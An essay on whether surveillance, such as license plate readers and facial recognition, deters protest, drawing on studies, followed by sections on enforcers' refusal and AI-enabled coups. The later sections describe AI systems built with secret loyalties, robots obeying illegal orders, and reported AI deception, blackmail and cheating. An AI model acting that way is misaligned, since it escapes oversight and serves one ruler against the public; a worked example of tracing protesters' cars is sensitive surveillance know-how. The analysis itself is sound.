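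Audit Assistance has a similar weakness. It checks for signs such as repeated searches for one plate or bursts of late-night searches. These might expose a stalker, but not an officer who looks up protesters' cars during a normal shift. Flock keeps the full criteria secret so that officers can't avoid them, and the ACLU points out that no independent evaluator has tested the tool. Langley argues that the misuse cases show that the logs work, because the logs helped to expose the officers. But nobody knows how many officers went undetected, so the cases don't show what share of offenders the logs help to catch.

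Flock also cut its default retention period from 30 days to seven, which would matter more for protesters because police cannot search deleted data. Langley wrote that over 90% of searches that lack a full plate number already happen within a week, so police would lose little. However, existing customers keep their current periods, such as Raleigh's 30 days. An agency can keep data for up to a year if an elected official or governing body approves. A new feature, Evidence Mode, lets detectives preserve records for a case beyond the normal limit. The ACLU warns that the feature could retain far more data than before if it preserved everything a search touched rather than the few results that matter.

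In December 2026, Flock told employees it would lay off about 28% of its staff, after some municipalities had cancelled their contracts. It still planned to launch another product to protect its license plate readers from abuse, Primack reported in *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff* (2026).

### How many crimes the cameras solve

Langley writes that Flock assists in more than a million solved crimes a year, and that in July 2026 it detected over 1,000 missing people and 20,000 stolen cars. The Inquirer article reports a weaker claim from the company, that the scans helped police investigate a million crimes. This claim is weaker because many investigations fail. Both claims come from Flock, which sells the cameras, and neither accounts for the crimes police would have solved without them.

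A city audit in Austin, Texas, provides a more independent check. It found that 75 million scans had led to 165 arrests, 133 prosecutions and the discovery of one missing person, The Barbed Wire reported. At that rate of one arrest per 455,000 scans, Flock's 240 billion scans a year would produce about 530,000 arrests, so the company's figure of one million is not absurd. But one city is a poor guide to the country, and an arrest is not the same as a solved crime. The audit also could not show what would have happened without the cameras. A better test would compare how the share of crimes solved changed in cities that installed readers and in similar cities that did not.

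The benefit is easier to see in individual cases. After an attacker killed 14 people on Bourbon Street in New Orleans on 1 January 2025, police used cameras and plate readers to trace where the attacker had gone since arriving in the city. They then shared seven terabytes of data with federal agencies, including the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations. The case also shows how much local data can reach the federal government once a city's police decide to share it, though few people would object to that in a terrorism case.

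### A car near a demonstration

Suppose that plate readers around a city square record 2,000 cars on the afternoon of a march. Protesters came in 300 of them, and the other 1,700 were just passing, so the list says little about any one driver. But the organisers hold another march on each of the next two Saturdays. If half of the protesters' cars return each time, 75 of them will be there for all three. If each of the other cars has a one in ten chance of passing again on a given Saturday, only 17 will appear three times. Police who compare the lists now have 92 cars, and about four in five belong to committed protesters. (People who work beside the square would make the real list less accurate.)

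Whether police can do this after the event depends on the retention period. If they start looking the day after the third march, a 30-day archive still has records from all three marches, while a seven-day archive has records from only the last. Police who had planned ahead could save the results each week.

Plate readers near an organiser's home may reveal even more than those around a square. Flock recommends its readers for neighbourhood entrances, among other places, and few strangers drive into a quiet estate on a weekday evening. If a dozen unfamiliar cars arrive within half an hour on the night before a strike, police can make a good guess at who was planning it. They could then add those plates to a hot list and stop the cars on the way to the picket line.

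A plate leads police to the car's owner, who may not have been driving, as in Maine. It also doesn't show why the car was there, so a reporter, a counter-protester and a nurse on the way to work all leave the same kind of record. Fixed cameras also miss marches held away from them. Peak recalled that as a police officer she had to choose which junctions would get a reader and then hope that events took place near them.

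EFF advises protesters to walk, cycle, take public transport, share a car or park some distance away. This is easy in the middle of a large city but harder for people who live three hours from the state capital, and a national protest against a stolen election would need many such people.

A federal government could search for them without owning any cameras or persuading thousands of cities to help. One cooperative police department with access to the national lookup could search every network that shares its data, and according to EFF, some local agencies have lent federal immigration officers their logins. A city that objected could keep its own cameras out of future searches by switching off sharing, but that would not delete results another agency had already saved.

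## Does surveillance reduce protest where it has been measured?

Police may identify everyone at a protest without having deterred anyone from coming. Comparing heavily watched places with lightly watched ones cannot by itself show whether surveillance reduces protest, because governments buy surveillance where they expect trouble. A city full of cameras may have more protests than its neighbours even if the cameras prevent some. Researchers therefore look for differences that don't depend on where the government expects trouble. The best studies have found them in the weather, in the posting of Catholic priests and along the borders of East German districts.

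### Facial recognition in China

Chinese police tend to buy facial recognition just after local unrest. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) found this in *AI-tocracy* by comparing police purchases with records of unrest. They searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found about 28,000 in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies. One police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people. The records of unrest came from a database that extracts events from news reports. It listed 9,267 incidents in China between 2014 and 2020, about a quarter of them protests and the rest public demands or threats.

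When unrest in a prefecture (a city and its surrounding area) rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), police purchases of facial recognition rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. A direct comparison could therefore make the software appear to cause unrest.

Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get around this. Weather can affect how easily people gather, and extreme weather can cause hardship that people blame on officials, but the weather does not depend on what the police have bought. They took 18 measures, such as rain, thunder and visibility, from 260 weather stations, and noted whether unrest had occurred elsewhere in China on the same day. They used a statistical procedure to pick the combinations that best predicted local unrest, then tested whether weather that usually brings unrest brought less of it where the police had already built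 up more facial recognition.

Weather that normally brings unrest had about a quarter less effect where prefectures had one standard deviation more facial recognition software. If a spell of such weather would normally bring 12 extra incidents across a group of prefectures, it would bring about nine across similar prefectures with that much more software. A comparable increase in the combined stock of facial recognition and high-resolution cameras cut the effect by at least half, but cameras alone did not reduce unrest.

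The result held after Beraja and colleagues controlled for local income, population and government revenue, which could affect both AI purchases and unrest. Good administration does not seem to explain it either, because AI bought by schools, hospitals and other public bodies was not associated with less unrest. A prefecture's past unrest and its leaders' career prospects also did not explain the pattern. Chinese censors could have distorted the news reports, but the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity.

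After all these adjustments, the estimated reduction is 28%, with a margin of error from roughly 2% to 54%. The police also chose where to buy the software, so unmeasured differences between prefectures could still affect the estimate. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

A more important limit for popular enforcement is that the database counts incidents, so a quarrel involving fifty workers and a march of fifty thousand people each count once. Beraja and colleagues also left out the few national-scale events. Their results suggest that facial recognition makes local unrest less frequent, but cannot show whether it would shrink a very large crowd.

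### Around the corner from the camera

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper for the American Sociological Association's August 2026 meeting, separates the effects of easily seen cameras from those of the less visible software that analyses their pictures. The researchers used image recognition to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view pictures from 577,637 locations in China, then compared the cameras' positions with those of 136,330 protests.

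The density of cameras in a city was not reliably related to its number of protests. Protests were rarer only within about 200 metres of the most heavily monitored places. There were signs that some had moved to streets 200 to 400 metres away, and the researchers found no effect beyond 400 metres.

The total number of protests could stay the same if cameras only moved them a short distance, and the increase nearby would be hard to detect because it would be spread over a larger area. The ring between 200 and 400 metres from a point has three times the area of the circle inside it. If cameras prevented three protests inside the circle, the ring would need only one more in each equal area to make up the loss. Moving may matter little to protesters who only want officials to notice them. It would matter more if they needed to block the entrance to a parliament or an electoral commission.

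By contrast, cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, and the difference was largest where cameras were densest. This agrees with Beraja and colleagues, who used another set of protest records. However, both studies measure facial recognition by purchases, and police may buy software that they never get to work.

Buying facial recognition after unrest should make the cities that have it look more prone to protest, so this bias cannot easily explain why they had fewer protests. But a city that buys the software may tighten its control in other ways at the same time, for example by sending officials to visit known petitioners, and those measures could explain some or all of the link between purchases and fewer protests.

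The researchers conclude that cameras deter protest only locally, while facial recognition helps police to pre-empt it by finding organisers early. The contrast gives this view some support, because if fear of being seen were enough to keep people at home, cameras should have reduced protest across whole cities. But residents may also have stayed at home because they had heard that the cameras could now recognise them. Protest counts can't distinguish between these explanations. Records of whom the police detained before planned protests would help, as would a survey of what residents knew.

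### Informers in Poland and East Germany

Surveillance by people increased protest in communist Poland. Two political scientists used formerly secret personnel records to count the secret police officers in each of the 297 municipalities of Upper Silesia, an industrial region. They compared these counts with 276 strikes organised in the name of the Solidarity trade union between 1980 and 1986. Each additional officer in a municipality was associated with 0.09 standard deviations more protest. The figure rose to 0.16 after accounting for lasting differences between municipalities and for events that affected the whole region in a given year.

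The same research found less sabotage where there were more officers. The government made people do unpaid "voluntary" work on some Saturdays, and many signed the attendance sheet but did little. The researchers treated low output on those days as sabotage, and each additional officer was associated with 0.07 standard deviations less of it. This is weaker evidence than the result for protest, because the output figures cover only 1975 to 1979 and the researchers could not rule out lasting differences between municipalities as an explanation.

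Here too, the police may have sent officers where they expected trouble, so the researchers compared communities by their priests. In the early years of communist rule, the secret police persuaded or blackmailed some Catholic priests into informing and helping to recruit others. The Church, which opposed the government, had sent most of these priests to their parishes before the scheme began, usually to fill a vacancy, so it was largely luck whether a community had a priest who would give in. Communities with such a priest later had more secret police, more protest and less sabotage. This method works only if the priests had no other effect on strikes some thirty years later, which is easier to believe because their spying was secret.

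Dissidents' accounts suggest why surveillance led to protest. Anger was the emotion they most often connected with being watched. Being suspected of working as an agent also gave people a reason to prove themselves. When Kazimierz Świtoń joined a Catholic society in Katowice in 1977, its members suspected him of being an agent and accepted him only after he took part in a public hunger strike.

Fear does not seem to explain the fall in sabotage. Solidarity's leaders discouraged slacking and vandalism because they did not want to give the government an excuse to use force, and sabotage was lower where the union had regional delegates. So people who opposed the government may have moved from quiet refusal to open protest. Both are forms of popular enforcement, and a count of strikes alone would not have shown the fall in sabotage.

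Angry people in Poland could join Solidarity, an unusually strong organisation to which about a quarter of Upper Silesia's population belonged in 1981. The researchers also doubted that digital surveillance would provoke as much protest, because people seldom notice it and it does not make them suspect their colleagues. They found that countries with more surveillance tended to have more protest. But governments that face protest have more reason to watch people, so this comparison cannot show that surveillance caused the protest, which is the problem the researchers had used the priests to try to avoid.

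East Germany offers evidence of the long-term effects of informers on a society. Its secret police, the Stasi, had far more informers in some districts than in others because each district office decided how to watch its own territory. Districts had almost no other powers, so *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) compared counties on either side of district borders, where people had lived under much the same policies but with different numbers of informers.

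The study used surveys that Germans answered after the Stasi was gone and the country had reunified in 1990. An increase in spying of one standard deviation, equal to over a third of the average level, lowered trust in strangers by 0.1 standard deviations. People in more heavily spied-on counties were also less interested in politics, less active in it and less likely to say they would vote. *The Long Shadow of Stasi Spying*, the research institute IZA's summary of an early version of the study, reported that voter turnout was also lower in those counties.

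The effect on trust is modest, but it outlasted the government that caused it. To enforce an election result, strangers must rely on each other, and lower turnout makes the result a poorer guide to what people want. But Stasi informers were friends, neighbours and colleagues of the people they reported on. Cameras don't involve that kind of betrayal, so the findings may not apply to them. Lichter and colleagues also did not measure protest.

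### What people expect of each other

Xu's *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences* tested whether digital surveillance would do the same damage as informers, in an experiment with 539 students at two Chinese universities in March 2019. The students answered on paper because people asked about online surveillance might censor themselves if they answered online.

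All respondents read about an imaginary dispute in which a university had moved students from a new dormitory to a worse one and refused to refund the difference. The students were thinking of petitioning the education ministry online, and those who took part could face punishment, such as interrogation and a mark on their record. Some respondents then read that informers among the students were reporting to the university, others that the university was monitoring the students digitally, and the rest that it did not know who was taking part. The main results come from 353 student respondents who answered the same questions before and after reading this news.

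On average, the students expected about 44% of the people in their hall to join the petition. Digital surveillance lowered that figure by 16 percentage points and informers by 18. Students' own willingness to join averaged 2.3 on a scale from 1 to 4, and digital surveillance lowered it by 0.28. The drop in willingness under informers was small enough to be due to chance. Xu suggests this is because students could hide an online petition from their friends.

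Xu's analysis also suggests that surveillance deterred students mainly by changing what they expected others to do. In the earlier example of the march, surveillance meant that the citizen had to be more confident of success before she would join. Xu's result suggests that it also makes her less confident. A student who would sign if she expected at least a third of the hall to join would sign when she expected 44%, but not when she expected 28%. The evidence that surveillance worked through expectations is weaker than the evidence that it had an effect, because Xu could randomly assign only surveillance, not students' beliefs.

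Informers lowered students' trust in each other by 1.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 0.6 for digital surveillance. Informers also lowered approval of the university by 1.4 points, while digital surveillance had no clear effect on it. If these results hold more widely, a government that replaces informers with software can discourage about as much protest while losing less approval, and it would be less likely to provoke the anger that led people to protest in Poland.

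Still, students risk nothing by answering a five-minute questionnaire about an imaginary petition. Xu argues that surveillance would deter other people even more, because students are especially ready to protest. That may be so, but surveillance cannot deter people who would never have protested anyway.

Xu used a real event to study the wider population. On 12 August 2015, explosions at a warehouse in the port of Tianjin killed 173 people. Censorship on the social network Weibo then rose about tenfold, while a national survey of almost 11,000 people was under way. Xu compared internet users interviewed in the two weeks before the explosions with those interviewed in the two weeks after. The second group was less confident that the law protected people who criticised the government in public, and more of them expected officials to obstruct petitions. Trust in other people did not clearly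 differ between the groups.

The explosions themselves could have had these effects, since many people blamed the government for them. Xu points out that confidence fell more in provinces where more counties had joined trials of camera networks. This supports the idea that surveillance was responsible, though those provinces may differ in other ways. The survey also recorded opinions about speaking out but not whether anyone spoke out less.

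### When people learn what the cameras are for

People may object little to digital surveillance only because they think of it as a way to catch criminals. In *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) ran two online experiments with a total of 2,133 Chinese internet users, most of them young. Everyone read that surveillance helps to keep order and control epidemics. Some also read that the state uses it to collect data on citizens' daily lives, some that the state uses it against dissent, and some read both. The examples included the use of health codes against bank depositors.

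Respondents then rated four kinds of surveillance from 1 (strong opposition) to 4 (strong support). Cameras in public places averaged about 3.35 and cameras in residential areas about 3.3. Support was much lower for tracking the location of people's phones, at about 2.7, and for analysing what people do on their phones, at about 2.2.

Reading both statements reduced support for all four. Support fell by 4% of the average rating for cameras in public places, but by almost 12% for phone tracking and 13% for analysing phone use. Learning that the state uses surveillance against dissent had a larger effect than learning that it collects data on everyone.

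Chen and Zhan measured disapproval, although their title uses the word "resistance". Respondents didn't have to protest, sign anything or switch off a phone. On average, those who read both statements still supported cameras in public places. Chen and Zhan also warn that people might get used to more surveillance over time, or turn further against it.

These results point to a difficulty for governments. Surveillance can deter people only if they know about it, but people who know what it is for like it less. A government that keeps its methods secret can avoid some of that disapproval and still use them to find organisers, but it gives up much of the deterrence. Street cameras are the exception, since everybody can see them and most people in these surveys approved of them.

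### Activists in the Netherlands and beyond

Most of the evidence from democracies comes from interviews, from which researchers learn how people experience surveillance but not how many it deters from protesting. In 2023 the climate group Extinction Rebellion blocked roads in The Hague. Storbeck, Jacobs and colleagues observed the group's protests and interviewed activists, police officers, journalists and others for *How do the increasing use of digital and AI-technology impact protests?* (2025).

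Storbeck and colleagues found a chilling effect, but also two other reactions, among police as well as activists. Some people became extremely cautious ("hyper-alertness"), while others became extremely open ("hyper-transparency"). These reactions can divide a movement, because members who hide their plans and members who publish them find it hard to work together. Police officers can also worsen tensions if they wear balaclavas to protect their own privacy, because protesters may find them more threatening.

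One student group in Poland also responded to surveillance with openness. Its members used their own names because they thought this would make it harder to conspire against them. Openness protects people who have already decided to accept the risk, but it is less useful to someone who must hide their involvement from an employer.

Dutch protesters interviewed for Amnesty International's *Recording Dissent* (2024) said they feared that police cameras would identify them and that this would have consequences. Amnesty International (2026) later found that Dutch police regularly visited peaceful protesters at home to question them. The police had promised in June 2025 to improve their policies on such visits, after Extinction Rebellion sued them. But when a protester named Paul complained about a visit, the police replied that the practice was common and denied acting unlawfully.

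A home visit, like the fines in the earlier example, could deter people without being severe if it were likely enough. Nobody has measured how likely Dutch protesters think a visit is, or how much they would mind one.

Gina Romero, the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of assembly, led a much broader study that also relied on interviews. It gathered testimony from 152 activists across 84 countries and territories, according to Computer Weekly's *Chilling effects of surveillance threaten democracy, UN finds*. That is fewer than two activists for each, so the study cannot show how common their experiences are in any one country.

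*The Quiet Erosion of Collective Action Under Digital Surveillance* (Romero, 2026) describes harm that a count of protests would miss. It reports that activists in nearly every region assume someone is watching them. Their organisations spend scarce money on digital security. Some withdraw from social media, which makes them less visible to donors, and some have deleted their websites and archives to protect staff. Colleagues, donors and even relatives keep their distance for fear of guilt by association. An organisation that closes for these reasons does not appear in the records as a cancelled march, but it can no longer call people to protest after a disputed election.

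The legal scholar Jon Penney has proposed a general explanation in the book *Chilling Effects*, which Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* (2026) summarises. People become more cautious when they feel watched, when a message or threat is aimed at them personally, when they are unsure what will happen and when authority stands behind the threat. These influences add up, and people who feel them both keep quiet and conform more closely to what others seem to expect. The essay argues that AI combines all four and will slow social change because fewer people will dare to live or think differently.

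Xu's results fit part of this explanation, since students who expected fewer others to join became less willing to join themselves. The Polish evidence fits it badly. The secret police had authority, watched people closely and personally, and left them unsure what it knew, yet more officers meant more strikes. The book's explanation would need to account for when people become angry enough to resist. The essay does not measure how much less people protest, and its claims about long-term social change would be hard to test within a few years.

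### From local unrest to a stolen election

The studies that count protests come from China and communist Poland, where the state could punish people with little interference from courts. In Xu's experiment, every student read about the punishment for joining, including those who then learned that the university could not identify them. The experiment therefore measures the effect of surveillance on people who already expect punishment. Surveillance might have much less effect where people trust a judge to protect them. But the Maine observers who gave up watching immigration arrests lived in a democracy with working courts, and one of them stopped because of a phone call.

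None of these studies observed people protesting against a stolen election. Most local unrest in China concerns matters such as wages, housing or land. Few people outside the area share such complaints, whereas a stolen election would affect the whole country. The vote count could also offset the low expectations that surveillance produced in Xu's students. A citizen who has just learned that 60% of voters rejected the government may expect a large crowd despite the cameras. If the government has hidden the true count, she won't have that figure.

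The estimate in *AI-tocracy* has a similar problem because it is based on unrest that a change in the weather can start or stop. People who would march against a stolen election even in a thunderstorm contribute little to the estimate, and surveillance may deter them less than it suggests. But a large crowd also needs more cautious people, who may be more like the people in the Chinese data.

Researchers could now measure this better in the United States. Thousands of towns have installed license plate readers at different times, some have since removed them, and the No Kings marches took place in many towns on the same days. Researchers could compare how turnout changed in towns that gained or lost the cameras with how it changed in similar towns that did neither. They would have to allow for people who drove to a march elsewhere, and be careful with towns that removed their cameras, because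 residents who campaign against surveillance are probably more likely than most to join a march.

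## Do governments still need people to carry out repression?

Mass protest often succeeds because some soldiers are unwilling to shoot. If all of them were willing, even a very large crowd could not remove the government. In August 1991, Communist hardliners seized power in Moscow and wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was holding out among thousands of supporters. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. In Belgrade in October 2000, the police guarding the federal parliament fired tear gas and then mostly gave way to the crowds who had come to make Slobodan Milošević accept his defeat.

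Enforcers do not always refuse, and a government can work around those who do. Iran's security forces have fired live rounds into crowds. In 1989, Xu Qinxian, the general commanding China's 38th Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The government removed him, sent the army in anyway, and later court-martialled him.

### The sergeant's choice

A police sergeant ordered to fire on a march faces a decision much like the marchers' own. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that obeying would trouble his conscience, a harm of 20. If he obeys and the government falls, its successor puts him on trial, which adds a harm of 50. If he refuses and the government survives, it sends him to prison, which is also a harm of 50. If he thinks the government will fall with probability q, his expected harm is 20 + 50q from obeying and 50(1 − q) from refusing, so he refuses if q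 is above 30%. A sergeant with no qualms about shooting would refuse only if q were above 50%.

An officer's estimate of whether the government will survive depends partly on the size of the crowd and on what he expects other officers to do, so officers have a coordination problem, as protesters do. If cameras keep most of the marchers at home, the government looks safer and he is more likely to obey, even though he isn't being watched himself.

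Enforcers can also disobey quietly by shooting wide, calling in sick or reporting that nobody was at home. Suppose commanders notice this only one time in five. The sergeant's expected loss from shooting wide is then 10(1 − q), which is always less than the 20 or more he would lose by obeying. He will therefore shoot wide even if he is certain the government will survive.

### The guardianship dilemma

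A ruler who builds a bigger, better-paid army to guard against refusal takes a risk, because an army strong enough to put down a revolt is also strong enough to remove the ruler. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. Milan Svolik argued in 2013 that a dictator who relies on soldiers to repress the public has to give them money, weapons and some independence, which they can use to demand more. In his account, the army is most likely to intervene openly when the threat from the public is moderate. A dictator who faces little unrest can keep the army weak, while one who faces a great deal has to concede so much that the army gets its way without a coup.

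Jack Paine argued in 2022 that soldiers can also be disloyal by standing aside while the public removes the ruler. A professional army may fight well, but its officers can expect to keep their careers under a new government, so they have less reason to fight for the old one. A force made up of the ruler's relatives or people from the ruler's home region has more to lose, but is likely to be worse at fighting.

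An elected government that refuses to leave office usually has to rely on a professional army that it did not build and whose officers expect to outlast it. Their doubts about supporting the government matter even if Bidner and colleagues are right that election losers leave because of bargains among elites, since army commanders are among those elites.

### Weapons and votes

According to an older argument, the weapons of an age determine how many people a ruler has to please. Aristotle associated cavalry with oligarchy, because few people could afford to keep horses, and navies with democracy. Athens depended on warships rowed by large crews, mostly from the poorer classes. In medieval Europe, men who could afford armour and a warhorse dominated warfare. Guns later let ordinary men with little training kill knights, and rulers came to need such men in large numbers. If this argument is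 right, armies of robots could again give power to the few people who own them.

The dates are a problem for the theory that governments give ordinary men the vote because they need them as soldiers. Longbows, pikes and guns had ended the armoured horseman's dominance by about 1500, but no large European country gave most men the vote for nearly three centuries after that. Absolute monarchs used guns very successfully in the meantime. In the twentieth century, Hitler and Stalin raised some of the largest armies in history from people who could not vote them out.

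A narrower version of the argument, about the size of armies rather than the type of weapon, has more support. In *Tearing at the Seams*, a literature review on automation and democracy, Von Knebel (2026) reports that most of Europe's universal suffrage laws came around major wars. Leaders who needed many citizens to fight and to pay higher taxes for the war offered them the vote in return. But wars can spread the vote in other ways. After defeat in 1918 brought down the German and Austrian emperors, the new republics gave women the vote.

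Von Knebel found much less support for the idea that armed citizens keep a government democratic, since gun ownership and democracy show little correlation across countries. Libyans had 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, but they still needed NATO's aircraft to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi four years later. Defenders of the idea reply that citizens don't have to be able to win, as long as they can make repression harder.

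From this and other evidence, von Knebel concludes that fear of overthrow is unlikely to have been the main reason for the rise of modern democracy. That conclusion may be too strong. The review focuses on transitions that rulers led or assisted, so by setting revolutions aside it omits many of the cases where fear would have mattered most. Also, according to von Knebel, Earl Grey, the prime minister who widened the British franchise in 1832, said he aimed to prevent the need for a revolution.

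Voting rights can also survive the end of the mass army. Britain stopped conscription in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took the vote away from the people it no longer called up. A change in weapons would therefore probably not end elections by itself. The people's power to enforce election results depends more directly on how many people must obey orders for a government to clear the streets.

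### Tracking the people who do the watching

China's local authorities employ grid workers to monitor the households in a small area and mediate conflicts there. *Under Watchful Eyes*, published by the Social Science Research Council, describes a ten-point penalty scheme for people who do this kind of surveillance. They lose one point for neglecting regular visits to the "key population" or failing to keep patrol records, and two to five points for failing to settle complaints and prevent collective action.

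Such penalties work only if managers can find out who skipped the visits. Han Zhang, a sociologist at Brown University, argues that the Chinese government has solved this problem by digitally monitoring its own workers as well as the public, an arrangement he calls a "two-layer panopticon". According to the Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance*, grid workers must now carry smartphones that track their movements in real time, and must upload live photographs to prove they are on patrol.

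Zhang's team collected 51,611 government contracts, which show where Chinese authorities bought tools for surveillance of the public and where they bought tools for tracking their own workers. Cities that used digital tools to monitor grid workers had a statistically significant drop in protests. Zhang thinks that monitoring the public and monitoring workers can each reduce protest, and that they may reinforce each other. He adds that tracking employees costs less than watching everyone and that the public finds it more acceptable.

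Cities choose whether to buy these tools, as they do with facial recognition. A city that starts tracking its grid workers may also hire more of them at the same time, which could explain some of the fall in protests. SSRC reports that human and digital surveillance both reduce protests, and that citizens are less likely to complain where there are more human agents. These agents know their neighbours' worries and fears, and adapt their approach to each person. If so, the software helps managers get more out of human enforcers but does not replace them.

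Tracking would also make it riskier for the sergeant to shoot wide. If a body camera let his commanders catch him nine times in ten, his expected penalty would be 45(1 − q) instead of 10(1 − q). He would then shoot wide only if he thought the government had more than about a 26% chance of falling, and would otherwise shoot to hit.

But a camera only helps against disobedience that officers try to hide. When a whole unit refuses openly, its commanders already know, and a government can hardly imprison its police in the middle of an uprising. Tracking may be more useful before the crisis, when the government can use it to find half-hearted officers and send others instead. It could also catch some of the local officials who, as Anastasopoulos and Lian argued, hide unrest from their superiors, though a grid worker can still photograph a front door and leave without knocking.

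### An army loyal to one person

Conscience or fear of prosecution can stop a person from carrying out repression, but a machine has neither. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history. Mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A leader whose AI systems obeyed no one else would not need to win over any of those soldiers.

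This could happen without anyone planning a coup at the start. In one of the report's scenarios, tension with a rival power leads officials to buy robots that replace human soldiers. The head of state argues that the robots must obey the commander-in-chief, and there is great pressure to deploy them quickly. Their makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first. As a result, the robots will carry out an illegal order in some circumstances.

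The report also considers secret loyalties. The head of an AI company could have its AI systems build a hidden loyalty into their successors, which would pass it on until it reached the robots the company's military customers use. A few people with sole access to the most capable AI could also hack into robots that others built.

A leader would not have to automate the whole army. Forethought points out that a few battalions have carried out successful coups when they could stop other forces from intervening. Suppose a government has 10,000 officers and needs 6,000 of them to hold the capital. It fails if more than 4,000 refuse. If drones and software let 2,000 officers do the same work, more than 8,000 would have to refuse for it to fail, and the government can choose the 2,000 it trusts most. Partial automation could therefore also ease Paine's problem, because a small force of loyalists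 would no longer be weak.

Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to write rules against helping with coups into their models' specifications and their government contracts. They want independent teams to test whether the models follow these rules, and auditors to search the models and their training data for secret loyalties. They also want security strong enough to stop even a company's senior executives from tampering with a model. They say governments should require all this when they buy AI, keep government AI out of partisan work, and make sure nobody can direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

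Davidson and colleagues also recommend buying military AI from several suppliers. If four companies each provided a quarter of the robots and a coup needed half of them, a secret loyalty in one company's robots would not be enough. But using several suppliers would not help if all four had openly built their robots to put the president's orders first. It would also be hard to persuade commanders to accept robots that judge orders for themselves, because they may not trust a machine to decide what is legal. Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards, though they expect some to be difficult for one person to undo.

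### How close the machines are

These scenarios require both AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking, and robots that can do everything a soldier does. In April 2025 Forethought said this was far beyond the AI of the time, but that many researchers and industry leaders thought it could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 that drone warfare was already happening in Ukraine but was not yet fully autonomous. According to the blog Windows on Theory, the large models behind chatbots are poorly suited to flying armed drones. An autonomous drone is useful mainly because it keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link, so its software has to run on board, but the largest models run in distant data centres.

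Controlling a city also requires police officers to do work that no drone can, such as searching flats, pulling people out of crowds and guarding them afterwards. A drone can follow a protester home or kill them, but a ruler may often want something in between, such as an arrest.

Office work is much closer to automation. Windows on Theory judged that the models of early 2026 could already do, or nearly do, much of the US tax agency's work, and this requires no advance in robotics. A bureaucracy of AI agents could be loyal to whoever controls their training or instructions, and would then not leak documents or refuse illegal orders. A government may therefore stop needing clerks, who could refuse to process an order, long before it stops needing soldiers.

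### What a ruler would still need

A government can clear protesters from a square in an afternoon, but to govern, it needs millions of people to cooperate for years. People who think a government has no right to rule can hide its opponents, cut its power lines and refuse to pay its taxes. The United States had far better weapons than the Taliban for 20 years and still could not secure Afghanistan for the government it supported. More robots would have won more fights, but they probably would not have persuaded Afghans that their government was legitimate.

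This is a good reason to doubt that machines alone could control a whole country. It applies less to an incumbent who has just lost an election with 45% of the vote, because such a leader has millions of supporters and needs only to subdue the rest. Legitimacy also matters less to a ruler whose income comes from mines or automated factories, or who is willing to kill or expel the people living near those sites.

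Delegation would also remain a problem. People would still have to maintain the machines, write their instructions and check that they work. Engineers who control the software could turn on the ruler as a palace guard could, so the guardianship dilemma would remain. The AI controlling the weapons might also be unreliable. Amodei, himself an AI developer, writes that AI systems have shown behaviour such as deception, blackmail and cheating, and that training them to follow instructions is more an art than a science.

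If the robots obey only the ruler, they have no commander when the ruler dies. If the ruler names an heir in advance, the heir has a reason to hasten the ruler's death. Davidson and colleagues fear that AI could instead keep pursuing a dead ruler's goals far into the future. Succession problems might shorten a dictatorship, but they would do little to help the public in the weeks after a stolen election.

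The public could still withhold its labour. Forethought warns that AI workers could make strikes ineffective, and von Knebel considers the automation of labour, together with rising inequality, a greater threat to democracy than automated armies or cheaper repression. But ports, hospitals and power stations still need people on site, and most rich countries raise most of their revenue by taxing what people earn and spend. Strikes will probably lose their force unevenly, so that a government may soon get through a strike by tax clerks with little disruption but could still be brought down by one of electricians.

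### When the supplier refuses

A government that replaces clerks and soldiers with AI still needs someone to supply it, so the companies that build AI can refuse to help with repression. Amodei argued in January 2026 that autocracies have been limited by their need for people to carry out orders, and that AI could remove this limit. He supports supplying AI to the armed forces and intelligence services of democracies, but considers its use for mass surveillance of a country's own people or for mass propaganda entirely illegitimate. He does not rule out fully autonomous weapons, but urges great caution because he fears that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

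Amodei writes that the US government could probably record every conversation on every street corner without violating the Constitution, and that AI could now use the recordings to infer most citizens' loyalties. He thinks existing law is inadequate and favours new civil liberties laws and perhaps a constitutional amendment.

Anthropic was then the only AI company cleared for confidential military work, according to DW. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). After months of failed negotiations, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a national security supply chain risk under two laws. He also barred military contractors from doing business with it, and President Trump banned it across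 the government. Anthropic says the March designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures in March. She rejected what she called the "Orwellian" idea that the government could brand a company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it (*Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*, Washington Examiner, 2026). In August she struck down one of the two designations as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety.

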